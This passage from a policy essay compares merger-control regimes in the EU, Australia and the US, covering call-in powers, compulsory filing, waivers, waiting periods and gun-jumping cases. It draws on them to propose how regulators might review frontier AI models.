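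These details determine which deals a regulator can call in. Illumina's worldwide sales in 2020 were about €2.8 billion and GRAIL had none in Italy, so the Italian authority probably couldn't have called in the deal. The Danish authority might have been able to, because Illumina's own Danish sales could count towards the 50 million kroner threshold.

Time limits differ too. Italy can call in a deal up to six months after it closes. Ireland has 60 working days from when the deal becomes public, the authority learns of it or the companies close it, whichever comes first. In its June 2026 statement, the European Competition Network asked countries to set clear deadlines, so that companies know when a deal can no longer be called in. CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms* adds that the network also wants informal guidance and a way for companies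 to file voluntarily. According to Willkie's *European Competition Network issues joint statement on merger call-in mechanisms* (2026), the statement covers purchases of start-ups, mergers in concentrated local markets, and roll-ups, in which a buyer acquires many small firms one at a time, as the dialysis chains did.

Authorities rarely use these call-in powers. Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority told a conference in June 2026 that nearly every country with such a power, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Denmark had called in two on consecutive days in August 2025. One was Uber's purchase of the owner of the taxi company Dantaxi, a deal that had already closed.

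Gray also described call-in powers as "pro-business", because they allow a country to raise its ordinary thresholds. Ireland received about 100 notifications in 2025 and expected its new thresholds, due on July 1, 2026, to cut that number by about half. If the Irish authority calls in one or two deals a year, companies will still make far fewer filings overall. Companies that worry about a call-in may still pay for legal advice, but that should cost less than going through 50 unnecessary reviews.

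### Nvidia's challenge

The Commission could still review some small deals after the Court of Justice's Illumina ruling. On the day of the ruling, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission would continue to accept referrals from countries that had jurisdiction under their own rules, according to TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal*. A country with a call-in power could therefore use it on a deal and then refer that deal to the Commission. Countries that couldn't do this had to drop their cases. Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* reports that seven authorities withdrew their referral requests about Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

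The first case to use this route was Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides computing work among AI chips. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, according to a Commission release in EU Reporter. The Italian authority called the deal in and referred it to the Commission on September 30, 2024. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission accepted the referral on October 31 and received Nvidia's filing on November 15. It considered whether Nvidia could use its strength in chips to shut out competing software, decided that customers would still have alternatives, and cleared the deal without conditions on December 20.

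Nvidia sued even though it had won approval. In the case summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it objected to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". It also argued that Italy had made the request too late (Digital Policy Alert, *Nvidia filed suit challenging EC's investigation of the Run:ai Labs acquisition*). At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia told the judges that the Commission was expanding its powers "without legislative intervention" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*).

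The wording of the Illumina ruling better supports the Commission, because Italian law did give Italy power over the deal. The court's reasoning gives Nvidia some support, because the court wanted companies to be able to tell in advance which regulator would review them, and no company can calculate whether an Italian official will see a concrete risk. But the Italian parliament chose that uncertainty when it passed the law, whereas in the GRAIL case the Commission had created it by changing its own policy.

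The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026. *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that nine countries, including France, Italy and Spain, had joined the case on the Commission's side, while Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, supported Nvidia. If Nvidia wins, countries will keep their call-in powers but may have to use them separately. Several authorities could then review the same deal at different times, which is the "huge headache" Gray described. That would be bad for companies too, because other buyers could face more reviews.

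### Reviewing a deal years later

Regulators can also use the ordinary rules against abusing a dominant position. In *Towercast* (2023), the Court of Justice confirmed that national authorities may apply those rules to a completed merger that the companies didn't have to notify. The buyer must already be dominant, and the takeover must substantially restrict competition, so the rules don't cover every harmful deal.

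France imposed the first fine under this approach in November 2025, on Doctolib, an online service for booking doctors' appointments that had bought a competitor in 2018. The authority fined it only €50,000 for the merger, because the law had been unclear at the time, and €4.6 million for other conduct. Patients and doctors had waited seven years for the decision, and after that long a regulator faces the same problem as in El Paso, because the companies have combined their businesses.

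The Commission has been slow too. In 2024 it opened an investigation into Zoetis, an animal health company it suspected of buying a competing medicine in development and ending the project. More than two years later, Weil noted that the Commission had announced nothing further.

### How much certainty companies need

Companies have good reasons to want a fixed rule for which deals get reviewed. Before signing, a buyer has to estimate how long the deal will take and agree on who bears the loss if a regulator stops it. An unexpected review can outlast the financing, and the target may lose staff and customers in the meantime. Regulators' discretion also gives competitors a chance to interfere. When the Dutch company Vanderlande bought Siemens's airport baggage business for €300 million, a German rival, Beumer, lobbied for a referral to the Commission. Portugal requested one in April 2026, about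 11 months after most of the deal had closed.

Regulators reply that a fixed threshold measures the wrong thing in markets where the main products don't exist yet, which are the markets where a merger can do the most damage. Companies can also deliberately stay below a known threshold, as many American companies seem to do.

On balance, the evidence favours a call-in power, provided it expires. The Commission rejected the Vanderlande referral because too much time had passed. Its guidance, since withdrawn, had treated six months after closing as the normal limit. A company can plan around a six-month risk by delaying integration or asking the regulator in advance. It can do very little about a risk that lasts for years, as the risk under *Towercast* does, so that ruling seems a poor substitute for a call-in power, even though its legal test is stricter.

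### When to call in a small AI agent

An AI law could combine a training-compute threshold with a call-in power in the same way, and list the reasons that justify using that power. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to designate smaller models, but sets no deadline for doing so.

Suppose a start-up releases an agent built on a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold. The regulator's best reason to call it in for review would be a test that other people can repeat. If researchers show that the agent can break into a realistic practice network without help, and that most models of its size cannot, the regulator has evidence of an unusual ability. It should then check whether attackers can already download a model that does the same thing. If they can, restricting this one will achieve little, as Anthropic argued about the Fable 5 directive.

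Other evidence could justify a call-in without such a demonstration. The developer may have distilled the agent from a frontier model, so its training compute understates its ability. Or customers may have given the agent control of something important, such as payments at thousands of companies, where an ordinary mistake could do great damage. A high score on a general programming test shouldn't be enough, since many useful and harmless agents would have one. Nor should a competitor's complaint, unless it comes with results that the regulator can reproduce.

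The deadline needs more adaptation. Most of the facts about a merger exist when it closes, so it makes sense to count six months from then. But users may discover what an agent can do long after its release, so the regulator's time should run from when it receives the evidence. It might have ten working days to call the agent in and another 30 to test it, after which the case would lapse unless new evidence emerged. A developer's agent could always be called in again, but the developer would know that each case would end quickly.

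Illumina's early closing suggests that the law should also specify whether a developer must suspend the agent during those 40 working days, and should let the developer appeal immediately. Illumina waited more than three years to learn that the Commission had no jurisdiction. After a wait that long, most AI models would be obsolete, and a developer that had obeyed an unlawful order would gain almost nothing from winning.

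## Australia's move from voluntary to compulsory filing

The European Commission knew about the GRAIL deal but had no power to review it. Australia's regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), could challenge a merger of any size, but until January 2026 companies didn't have to tell it about their deals or wait for its decision before completing them.

### Asking for an opinion

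Under the old system, companies could ask the ACCC for an informal review, with no fee, no set form and no legal deadline. If the ACCC had no objection, it told them that, based on what it knew at the time, it did not intend to sue. If it objected and the companies went ahead, it had to ask the Federal Court to stop them.

The ACCC considered about 330 mergers a year. The Australian Treasury's *Merger Reform* (2024), which sets out the government's case for change, uses records of workers moving between businesses to estimate that about 1,500 take place each year, so the ACCC saw roughly a fifth of them. Most mergers are harmless, and compulsory systems also exempt many of them, so this share isn't alarming in itself.

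How the ACCC found out about deals is more worrying. In the 2022–23 financial year it considered 366 mergers, and it knew about 186 of them only because the Foreign Investment Review Board had passed them on. Foreign buyers must report many purchases to the government and wait for approval, a requirement that did not apply to an Australian chain buying a local rival. So about half the cases in the voluntary system came from a compulsory one that selected them by the buyer's nationality, and very few of them raised any concern about competition.

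Petstock, Australia's second-largest chain of specialist pet shops, made many acquisitions between 2017 and 2022 without directly notifying the ACCC. The ACCC learned of them only when the supermarket company Woolworths tried to buy 55% of Petstock. It was concerned about four of the deals, which covered more than 50 shops, and in December 2023 it accepted Petstock's offer to sell some of its businesses. In 2015, the ACCC learned from complaints that Primary Health Care had already bought a competitor's pathology business in Queensland, leaving only two major providers in the state. Primary agreed to sell the business 16 months later.

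Companies that did notify the ACCC were still free to close their deals before its review ended. The Australian Treasury's *Merger Reform* (2023), an earlier consultation paper, describes how the fertility company Virtus told the ACCC in August 2021 that it planned to buy a competitor, Adora. On October 8, during the review, Virtus said it would close the deal a week later. The ACCC went to court on October 13 and won an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. Qube notified the ACCC in September 2021 that it planned to buy a terminal in Newcastle, and closed the deal 22 days later without waiting for the review to finish. The ACCC decided not to pursue the matter.

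### A case with some gaps

The ACCC could point to six examples of worrying unreported mergers in eight years, some of them involving several deals. The Australian Treasury estimated from these that at least one significant merger a year went unreported. The true number could be much higher, because the examples include only deals the ACCC found out about.

To illustrate the possible harm, Treasury used the pet shop market, which had revenue of 3.7 billion Australian dollars in 2023. (All sums below are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise.) If a merger raised prices by 5% for two years, customers would lose:

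$3.7 billion × 0.05 × 2 = $370 million

This assumes that every pet shop in the country raises its prices, including those Petstock never bought, so the real harm from a 5% increase at the merged shops would probably be much smaller.

Treasury also estimated the benefits of effective merger control at $340 million to $732 million a year. It took American and British regulators' estimates of what they save consumers and scaled them to the size of Australia's economy. The higher figure comes from the UK, where filing is voluntary, so the estimates support having an effective regulator but are weak evidence on whether filing should be compulsory. Treasury conceded that Australia already enjoyed some of the benefit, and that it lacked evidence linking mergers to the country's decline in competition.

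Compulsory filing also does not stop a regulator from misjudging the deals it reviews. In 2017 the ACCC let Caltex take over the Milemaker petrol stations. It later found that prices nearby had risen by about 0.8 cents a litre, costing motorists around $6 million a year.

The stronger argument for compulsory filing is that, under the old system, companies chose what to tell the ACCC and could threaten to close their deals before it finished its review. Treasury considered keeping filing voluntary and offering immunity from being sued to companies that obtained clearance. It rejected the idea because it doubted that immunity would persuade the companies that were avoiding the ACCC to file.

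### The compulsory system

Companies could try the new process voluntarily from July 2025, and it became compulsory on January 1, 2026. The ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions* gives the main thresholds, which use revenue earned in Australia:

| Threshold | Size of the companies | What triggers a filing |
|---|---|---|
| Large merged firm | Buyer and target together: at least $200 million | Target's revenue of at least $50 million, or a deal worth at least $250 million worldwide |
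| Very large buyer | Buyer: at least $500 million | Target's revenue of at least $10 million |
| Serial purchases, large merged firm | Buyer and target together: at least $200 million | At least $50 million in combined revenue from similar businesses bought over three years |
| Serial purchases, very large buyer | Buyer: at least $500 million | At least $10 million in combined revenue from similar businesses bought over three years |

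The deal-value test can cover a target with hardly any sales, but only if it carries on business in Australia, so the GRAIL deal might not have required filing there either. Coles and Woolworths, the two big supermarket chains, must report every supermarket business they buy, however small.

The rules on serial purchases cover companies that buy many small competitors one at a time. Suppose a chain of vets with $600 million in revenue buys clinics with $3 million in revenue each. The first three add up to $9 million, so the chain doesn't have to file. The fourth brings the total to $12 million, so the chain must file for that purchase and each later one while the three-year total stays at $10 million or more. When the ACCC reviews the fourth purchase, it can consider the effect of all four together. Earlier purchases with revenue below $2 million don't count, so the chain could buy 20 clinics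 with $1.9 million in revenue each and never have to file.

The ACCC has up to 30 business days for a first review (Phase 1) and can approve a deal after 15. An in-depth review (Phase 2) adds 90. The ACCC can now prohibit a merger without going to court, though the companies can appeal to a tribunal. Before the system began, Treasury expected fees of around $50,000 to $100,000 for most deals, with an exemption for small businesses.

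If companies close a reportable deal without approval, the deal is automatically void. The law firm Arnold Bloch Leibler explains that the buyer then doesn't legally own what it paid for, even if the merger was harmless. The buyer can ask a court to uphold the deal, but only within six years of closing.

Companies whose deal meets a threshold but seems harmless can apply for a waiver from full filing. If the ACCC refuses, they must file in full and begin a new review period, according to JD Supra's *Australian merger control*.

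### Six times as many waivers as expected

Brattle's *Your Local Experts in Merger Analysis* (2026) gives the ACCC's monthly forecasts, and Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime* (2026) gives the results. For the first six months of compulsory filing they compare as follows:

| January to June 2026 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver applications | 50 | 286 |
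| Full filings | 167 | 145 |
| Total | 217 | 431 |

At that rate the ACCC would receive more than 860 applications in a year, whereas Treasury had expected 300 to 500 filings. Waivers account for all of the excess, because full filings came in below forecast. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, reports that many of the waiver applications were for local businesses such as pubs, vets and car dealers, and that the ACCC refused only 14 in six months, or about 5% of applications.

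Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's new merger control regime* (2026) treats the large number of waivers as a sign that the system catches too many harmless deals. The same firm's *Merger reform update* (2026) attributes the number partly to the penalty for failing to file. A buyer that wrongly decides it doesn't need to file could lose its legal title to the business, so cautious lawyers file whenever they are in doubt. Flack and Green's *Six months in* (2026) adds that some of the exemptions are ambiguous.

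These complaints are fair, but a filing can be useful even if the deal turns out to be harmless. Pubs and vets serve local customers, as dialysis clinics do, and a cheap purchase can remove the only competitor in town. The ACCC often can't tell which purchases do this until it has looked at them.

The ACCC decided 92% of waivers and filings within 20 business days. In the first 100 days, the median was 17 business days for a full filing and 12 for a waiver, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Assessing the first 100 days of Australia's new merger regime* (2026). But a harmless deal takes about as long as it did before, and now involves more paperwork. The ACCC used to handle 93% of informal reviews confidentially, in a little over three weeks on average. When Treasury promised to cut Phase 1 by 60%, it was comparing the new limit with the old public reviews, which were rare.

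The official times also leave out preparation. Mallesons complains in *Merger reform one quarter in* that many deals need weeks or months of discussion with the ACCC before the companies file. Katdare, Zotova and colleagues (2026) also report longer preparation and higher costs for their clients in *The Lookback*.

The ACCC replied that the system is "working as expected", as quoted by JD Supra. In a September speech, *Competition and consumer law responding to economic change*, ACCC chair Cass-Gottlieb (2026) called the reform the most significant strengthening of Australia's merger rules in more than fifty years and said the ACCC was starting to see improvements in identification.

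There is little public evidence so far that compulsory filing has improved detection. The ACCC had moved six deals to Phase 2 by the end of June, and Johnson Winter Slattery's *The Lookback* (2026) lists the outcomes known by mid-July. The fuel retailer Ampol was allowed to buy its competitor EG after 147 business days, on condition that it sold 41 sites. The ACCC blocked a purchase by Coles in Kalgoorlie, Western Australia, after 133 business days, its first prohibition under the new system. Peter Warren, a car dealer, withdrew its bid for Wakeling once the deal reached Phase 2.

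Ampol and Coles both filed in late 2025, before they had to, so neither case is an example of a harmful merger that came to light only because the law forced the companies to report it. Peter Warren, which filed in March 2026, may be one. The early filings don't show that the old system would have caught the Ampol and Coles deals, because both companies knew that compulsory filing was coming.

The government has kept the main thresholds but changed other rules. In October 2025 it announced wider exemptions for low-risk deals, according to the Australian Treasury's *Refinements to exemptions proposed for new merger regime* (2025). On April 1, 2026, it extended the filing duty to more purchases of shares and individual assets. On July 2 it introduced a bill to soften the consequences of a missed filing. An indexing rule will raise the thresholds each year from January 2027, and Ashurst expects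 a full review of the system in January 2029.

### Why voluntary filing works better in Britain

The United Kingdom has kept voluntary filing, though British companies have more reason to report a doubtful deal than Australian ones had. The UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), estimates in an assessment of its own work that merger control saved British consumers an average of £652 million a year from 2020–21 to 2022–23.

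When Virtus threatened to close, the ACCC had a week to persuade a judge to intervene. The CMA can issue a hold-separate order itself, requiring the companies to run the two businesses separately until it finishes investigating. The Australian Treasury notes that the CMA can do this up to four months after a merger closes. A buyer under such an order has paid for a company it can't combine with its own, so delay costs it money, much as it would before closing. The CMA can also make the buyer sell the company. Facebook bought Giphy, a library of animated images, without first notifying the ACCC, and the CMA investigated the completed deal and ordered Facebook to sell.

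This depends on the CMA noticing the deal in time. Facebook's purchases are widely reported, but few people would have noticed Petstock buying another group of pet shops. The UK itself makes filing compulsory for some local deals. Certain large grocery chains must notify the CMA when they buy a grocery store with more than 1,000 square metres of retail space.

Voluntary filing therefore seems to suit large, visible deals, provided the regulator can freeze them quickly on its own authority. Australia's regulator lacked that authority, and many of the deals it missed were small.

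### Silence, waivers and model updates

The voluntary US framework for AI gives developers a weaker reason to take part, because staying out carries no penalty and Anthropic's cooperation before launch did not stop the government from halting Fable 5. A better law would make failing to report a model riskier than reporting it. It could let the regulator suspend an unreported model at once on credible evidence of danger, but give a developer that had reported its model a few days to fix the problem first, unless the danger was immediate.

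That might be enough for leading models sold to the public, but not for internal use, which a regulator can't see. Reporting of internal use would have to be compulsory.

With waivers like Australia's, a compulsory system could cover more models without delaying most of them. A law might set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure, and offer a waiver within ten business days to any model that is no better at dangerous tasks than models already widely available. Brattle reports that the ACCC refuses some waivers because the companies haven't provided enough information. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a waiver to a developer that had run no tests, though it would also have to repeat some of the tests that other developers had run.

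Even short applications take staff time to review. The ACCC received 108 waiver applications in the first quarter of 2026 and 178 in the second, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noticed that recent ones were taking longer. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes would add to the workload, because AI developers would apply for waivers they didn't need.

The rule on serial purchases would be useful for AI, because a developer can improve a model through many updates that are each too small to count as a substantial modification. Suppose a law requires a new filing when an update raises a model's score on a standard hacking test by at least 10 percentage points. If the model scores 40% at its review and three updates take it to 43%, 47% and 51%, none of them requires a filing, even though together they raise the score by 11 points.

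To catch a series of updates that together add a lot of ability, a regulator would do better to compare the current model, with its current tools, against the last version it reviewed. Each full review would then set a new starting point. Adding up the compute used in each update, as Australia adds up revenue, would work poorly. Each clinic a chain buys brings more customers, but an update may make a model safer, and connecting a model to a powerful new tool takes no training compute. The regulator would have no reason to copy Australia's three-year limit, because a slow series of updates can add as much ability as a fast one.

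## The US waiting period and the dispute over the filing form

The ACCC decided most of its early filings within 20 business days. The American agencies have about as long for a first review, 30 calendar days, but they don't have to reach a decision. If they do nothing, the companies may close the deal when the waiting period ends. The agencies therefore need to spot a harmful merger quickly, and since 2023 the FTC and business groups have disagreed about how much information companies should have to provide when they file.

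### The first 30 days

The 30-day waiting period starts only when the forms are complete and the buyer has paid the fee. If FTC staff find a gap in a form, the companies have to fill it before the period starts, according to the FTC guidance that Collins reprints.

Companies can ask for early termination, which ends the wait as soon as both agencies have finished their review and decided not to act. The agencies can refuse, and in February 2021 they stopped granting these requests. They have since resumed but grant far fewer than before. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* shows that they granted 861 of 1,133 requests in fiscal year 2020 and 265 of 911 in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September.

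Sometimes an agency still has questions after 30 days but isn't worried enough to issue a second request. The buyer can then withdraw its filing and submit it again, which starts a new 30-day period and gives the agency about 60 days in total. Companies accept the delay to avoid a second request. The FTC has cited a 2014 American Bar Association estimate that a second request costs the recipient $4.3 million on average and adds 7.9 months.

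Few deals get that far. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies opened an initial investigation into 189 deals, or 9.7% of those eligible for a second request, and issued 41 second requests. They took enforcement action against 16 reported deals that year, including those the companies abandoned or changed under pressure.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Second requests | Share of eligible deals | Early terminations granted |
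|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 |

The workload has since grown. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) adds up the FTC's preliminary monthly counts for fiscal year 2026 and gets 2,555 deals. The final figure will probably be lower, because the preliminary total for the previous year was about 5% too high.

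### Ten months for a full investigation

An investigation after a second request takes much longer than the extra 30 days the law provides, partly because the companies need months to collect the documents. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* puts the average length of a significant US investigation at 12.3 months in 2025 and 10.8 months in the first quarter of 2026. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) found an average of 9.9 months in the first half of 2026 for second-request investigations with a published outcome.

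The other reason is the timing agreement, in which the companies promise not to close the deal for a set period after complying, for example 60 to 90 days (Davis Polk, 2026). The agency gets time to prepare a lawsuit, and the companies get to meet its leaders and argue against a suit. The FTC and a group of states sued on December 2, 2026 to stop the uniform company Cintas from buying its competitor UniFirst. Both companies had certified compliance two months earlier, so they had evidently waited longer than the basic 30 days.

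In July 2026 the Justice Department revived a quicker version of its second request review. The companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the main concern. The department can then close the case, narrow its request or insist on everything. If the quick route fails, the companies still have to comply with the request, and they have also promised to wait longer afterwards, as Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* explains.

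### From 37 hours to 105

For 46 years, companies filled in much the same form. In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information, which it later cut to about 20. Under the version that took effect on February 10, 2025, companies had to explain why they wanted to merge, where they competed and whether they supplied each other. They also had to hand over documents from the person leading the deal team.

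The FTC estimated that the average time to prepare a filing would rise from 37 hours to 105. The government priced the extra 68 hours at $583 each:

68 × $583 = $39,644 per filing

3,515 filings × $39,644 ≈ $139.3 million a year

Two companies usually file for each deal, so by the government's estimate the form added about $79,000 in costs per deal. That is less than the $110,000 filing fee on a $300 million purchase. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that sued to overturn the form, thought the estimate was far too low.

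The FTC thought the new form would help it find harmful mergers that it had missed with the old one. It also expected to save time, because its staff were spending much of the first 30 days asking companies, customers and competitors for basic facts that the filers already knew. With those facts on the first day, the FTC expected fewer withdrawn filings and narrower second requests.

Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck the form down on February 12, 2026. The HSR Act lets the FTC demand information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may be illegal. Kernodle's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) relies on earlier cases to conclude that this phrase requires benefits that reasonably outweigh the costs. The FTC's lawyers were asked repeatedly but could not name one illegal merger since 1978 that the new form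 would have prevented.

The FTC had pointed to the hospital study by Brand and colleagues, which found price increases after some reported mergers. But the agency had issued second requests in the problematic cases, so the old form had already alerted it. The court attributed the failure to a lack of resources, weak evidence or error. It also objected that any time saved would come from the roughly 8% of deals the agencies investigate, while every filer would bear the cost. The FTC had not adequately explained why it couldn't ask only those few companies for more information.

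### Was the court asking too much?

The FTC's lawyers called the demand for a past example "an insanely lofty standard". According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the agency also argued that the judge had applied the wrong test.

The FTC has a point, because when a harmful merger gets through after the form left something out, the agency usually doesn't examine it, and nobody learns what a better form would have shown. The form would also be worthwhile even if it helped the agency stop only a few harmful mergers. If a merger raises prices by 5% in a market with $3 billion in annual sales, customers lose about $150 million a year, which is more than the form's total annual cost. But the FTC said it had reviewed past investigations and found information that would have changed its decisions, so it should have been able to describe at least one such case.

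Critics of the form think the agencies should ask for more information only when a filing looks worrying. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calculates that an average of 2.7% of reported deals received a second request between fiscal years 2004 and 2024, so about 97 filers bear the cost of the form for every three that get a close look. ICLE would prefer that the agencies send letters asking selected companies to provide information voluntarily. It particularly objects to making companies write new essays about their deals, but would keep some of the new questions, such as whether a company's directors also sit on a competitor's board.

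Voluntary letters should work fairly well in merger review, because a company that ignores one risks a second request. ICLE's proposed safe harbour is less convincing. It would give a shorter form to mergers that score below a set level, such as 5%, on an index of the pressure to raise prices. In a simple case, the index is the share of one company's lost customers who would switch to the other, multiplied by the other's profit margin. If 10% would switch and the margin is 40%, the index is 4%, so the companies would get the shorter form. But the companies would have to estimate how many customers would switch, which gives them an incentive to guess low.

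The critics also want fewer questions about supply relationships. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* that these relationships on their own very rarely lead to a second request. Illumina's purchase of GRAIL is a counterexample, since the whole concern was that Illumina supplied GRAIL's rivals. But the FTC challenged that deal years before the new form existed, which suggests that the old form could be enough.

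ICLE also argues that a longer form deters useful mergers, especially small ones. Companies rushed to file before the form changed, reporting 213 deals in February 2025 and only 75 in March. But the total for the year was barely lower than the year before, so a large deterrent effect is unlikely, although other changes in the economy could be hiding a small one.

The old form came back into use on March 19, 2026, after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Six days later, the FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asked for views on what to change. The agencies still consider the old form inadequate, but say they want to reduce the burden on deals that raise no concerns. Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports that the appeal is on hold until December 31,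 and that the agencies expected to propose a new rule by then. That rule might also cover acquihires like Nvidia's deal with Groq. The agencies do not appear to have published a proposal by early December. For now, companies may still use the longer form.

### When the agency is too busy

A better form won't help much if nobody has time to read it. What happens then depends on whether silence counts as approval.

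Suppose an agency can properly screen 150 filings a month but receives 200. Under the American rule, 50 deals a month close without proper screening. If one in 100 is harmful, the agency misses a harmful deal every two months and probably never finds out. Under a rule that requires express approval, none of the 50 can close, so the queue grows by 50 a month. After a year, 600 deals are waiting, almost all of them harmless, and screening them would take the agency four months.

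Something like the first case may have happened in fiscal year 2021, when the number of reported deals more than doubled but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. At the previous year's rate, the agencies would have issued just over 100. This doesn't prove that they missed anything, since the extra deals may have been unusually harmless, but an overstretched agency would produce the same pattern under this rule. The hospital mergers suggest that resources can also run short after a second request. In 2025 the DOJ dropped a merger lawsuit, and its antitrust chief later spoke of the need to consider trade-offs in using "limited taxpayer-funded resources", according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2025* (2025).

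An approval rule at least makes understaffing visible, because companies waiting in the queue will complain to politicians, who can hire more staff. Customers harmed by a merger that nobody examined are much less likely to complain, since they may not know why prices went up. But an agency under pressure to clear a queue can approve deals without reading them properly, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee a real review.

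For mergers, the American default seems reasonable. Most deals are harmless, the agencies can still sue after the waiting period, and the worst mistakes cost money. The same default would be much riskier for an AI model that could help someone carry out a lethal attack.

### What evaluators can finish in 30 days

The voluntary federal framework for AI gives the government up to 30 days with a model, the same as the first merger waiting period. During the disputes of summer 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went from limited to general release in 13 days, with further testing in between. After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and CAISI tested it, all within 18 days. So a month seems long enough to run established tests or to check whether a particular fix works.

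The waiting period is too short for testers to find every weakness. Government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of its safeguards. Users also far outnumber testers. Ten people working eight hours a day for 21 working days put in 1,680 hours. If a million people each use a new model for ten minutes on its first day, they put in about 167,000 hours, roughly 100 times as many, though only a few of them are trying to break it.

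Longer reviews could outlast the time between model releases. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5 on June 9. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra no earlier than September. If a developer releases major models about two months apart, a 30-day review takes up half that time. This might not slow the developer much, because it can train the next model while evaluators test the current one. But during a ten-month investigation, as in merger control, the developer would release about five more models.

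### A short form for all, a deep review for a few

An AI regulator could avoid that by splitting the review into two stages. Every developer of a frontier model would file a short form, and the regulator would have ten working days to decide whether to look further. If it did look further, it would get access to the model and another 30 days. The 30 days would pause whenever the developer was late in supplying something.

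The dispute over the merger form suggests that regulators should ask mostly for documents the developer already has. The developer could send its test results, internal risk assessments, a list of the tools the model can use and a summary of what has changed since the last version the regulator reviewed. It would be worth adding one question about which dangerous abilities the developer did not test for, because otherwise a developer could make a model look safe by testing very little.

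The deep review could begin with the question most likely to settle the matter, as in the DOJ's quicker second requests. If the worry is hacking, evaluators might spend the first week testing whether the model can break into a realistic network without help. If it can't, even with good tools and several attempts, they could stop there. If they found a serious weakness on day 25, the developer could fix it, then withdraw and resubmit the filing to give the evaluators time to test the fix.

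The regulator should also choose a few models at random for deep review, even when the short form looks fine. This would produce the evidence that the FTC lacked in Texas. If reviewers keep finding dangers that the short form missed, the regulator can show that it needs to ask for more information, and if they find nothing, it can drop some questions.

The staff needed would depend mainly on how many models get the deep review. Suppose developers file for 60 models a year. The merger agencies issue second requests for 2% or 3% of deals, and at that rate one or two models would get the deep review. An AI regulator would probably need to examine a much larger share, because a compute threshold is meant to pick out the most capable models. If it chose 12 for cause and three at random, the deep reviews would take up to 450 days of testing a year. One team couldn't do that much testing in a year,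 and several models might arrive in the same month.

The regulator will sometimes fall behind, so the law should say what happens when it doesn't respond in time. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the law could let the developer release it, since the regulator can order it switched off later. If the developer plans to publish the model's files, the law should require express approval, because nobody can recall them. An understaffed regulator could then delay open models for no good reason, which would hurt the small companies and researchers who rely on them. To limit such delays, the law could let a developer ask a court after 60 days to order the regulator to decide, with the model staying unpublished until the regulator does.

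## Penalties for closing early: EP Energy and Altice

A waiting period gives a regulator time only if companies wait. Merger law imposes fines for gun-jumping, which companies can commit in three ways.

Merging companies can fail to file, in which case the regulator may never learn of the deal. In 2026 the medical device makers Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay a combined $12 million in such a case, according to White & Case's *HSR compliance* (2026). Companies can also file but close the deal during the waiting period, as Illumina did with GRAIL. Or they can hold off closing but let the buyer start making the target's decisions, which is harder to spot because the two companies are still separate on paper. This happened in the EP Energy and Altice cases, where the companies had filed and did not formally close until the regulator had cleared the deal.

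### Ninety-four days at EP Energy

In July 2021 two oil producers under common management, XCL and Verdun, agreed to buy a competitor, EP Energy, for $1.445 billion. XCL competed with EP in the Uinta Basin of Utah, and Verdun did in the Eagle Ford area of Texas. The waiting period lasted until March 25, 2022, when the FTC allowed the deal on condition that the companies sell EP's Utah business.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) alleges that the buyers took over much of EP's business on the day they signed. The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the complaint quotes extensively from their emails.

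The contract required EP to get the buyers' approval for any operation costing more than $250,000, a low threshold in oil drilling. EP also needed approval to hire field workers, and in practice it asked permission for purchases as small as gauges. XCL changed EP's well designs and choice of suppliers.

XCL also stopped EP from bringing new wells into production. On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm the instruction to "shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close". (Fracs are the fracturing jobs that start oil flowing from a drilled well.) The executive warned that EP had already sold more oil than it could now deliver. XCL confirmed the halt and accepted the consequences. EP resumed work about three weeks later, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate the deal in full.

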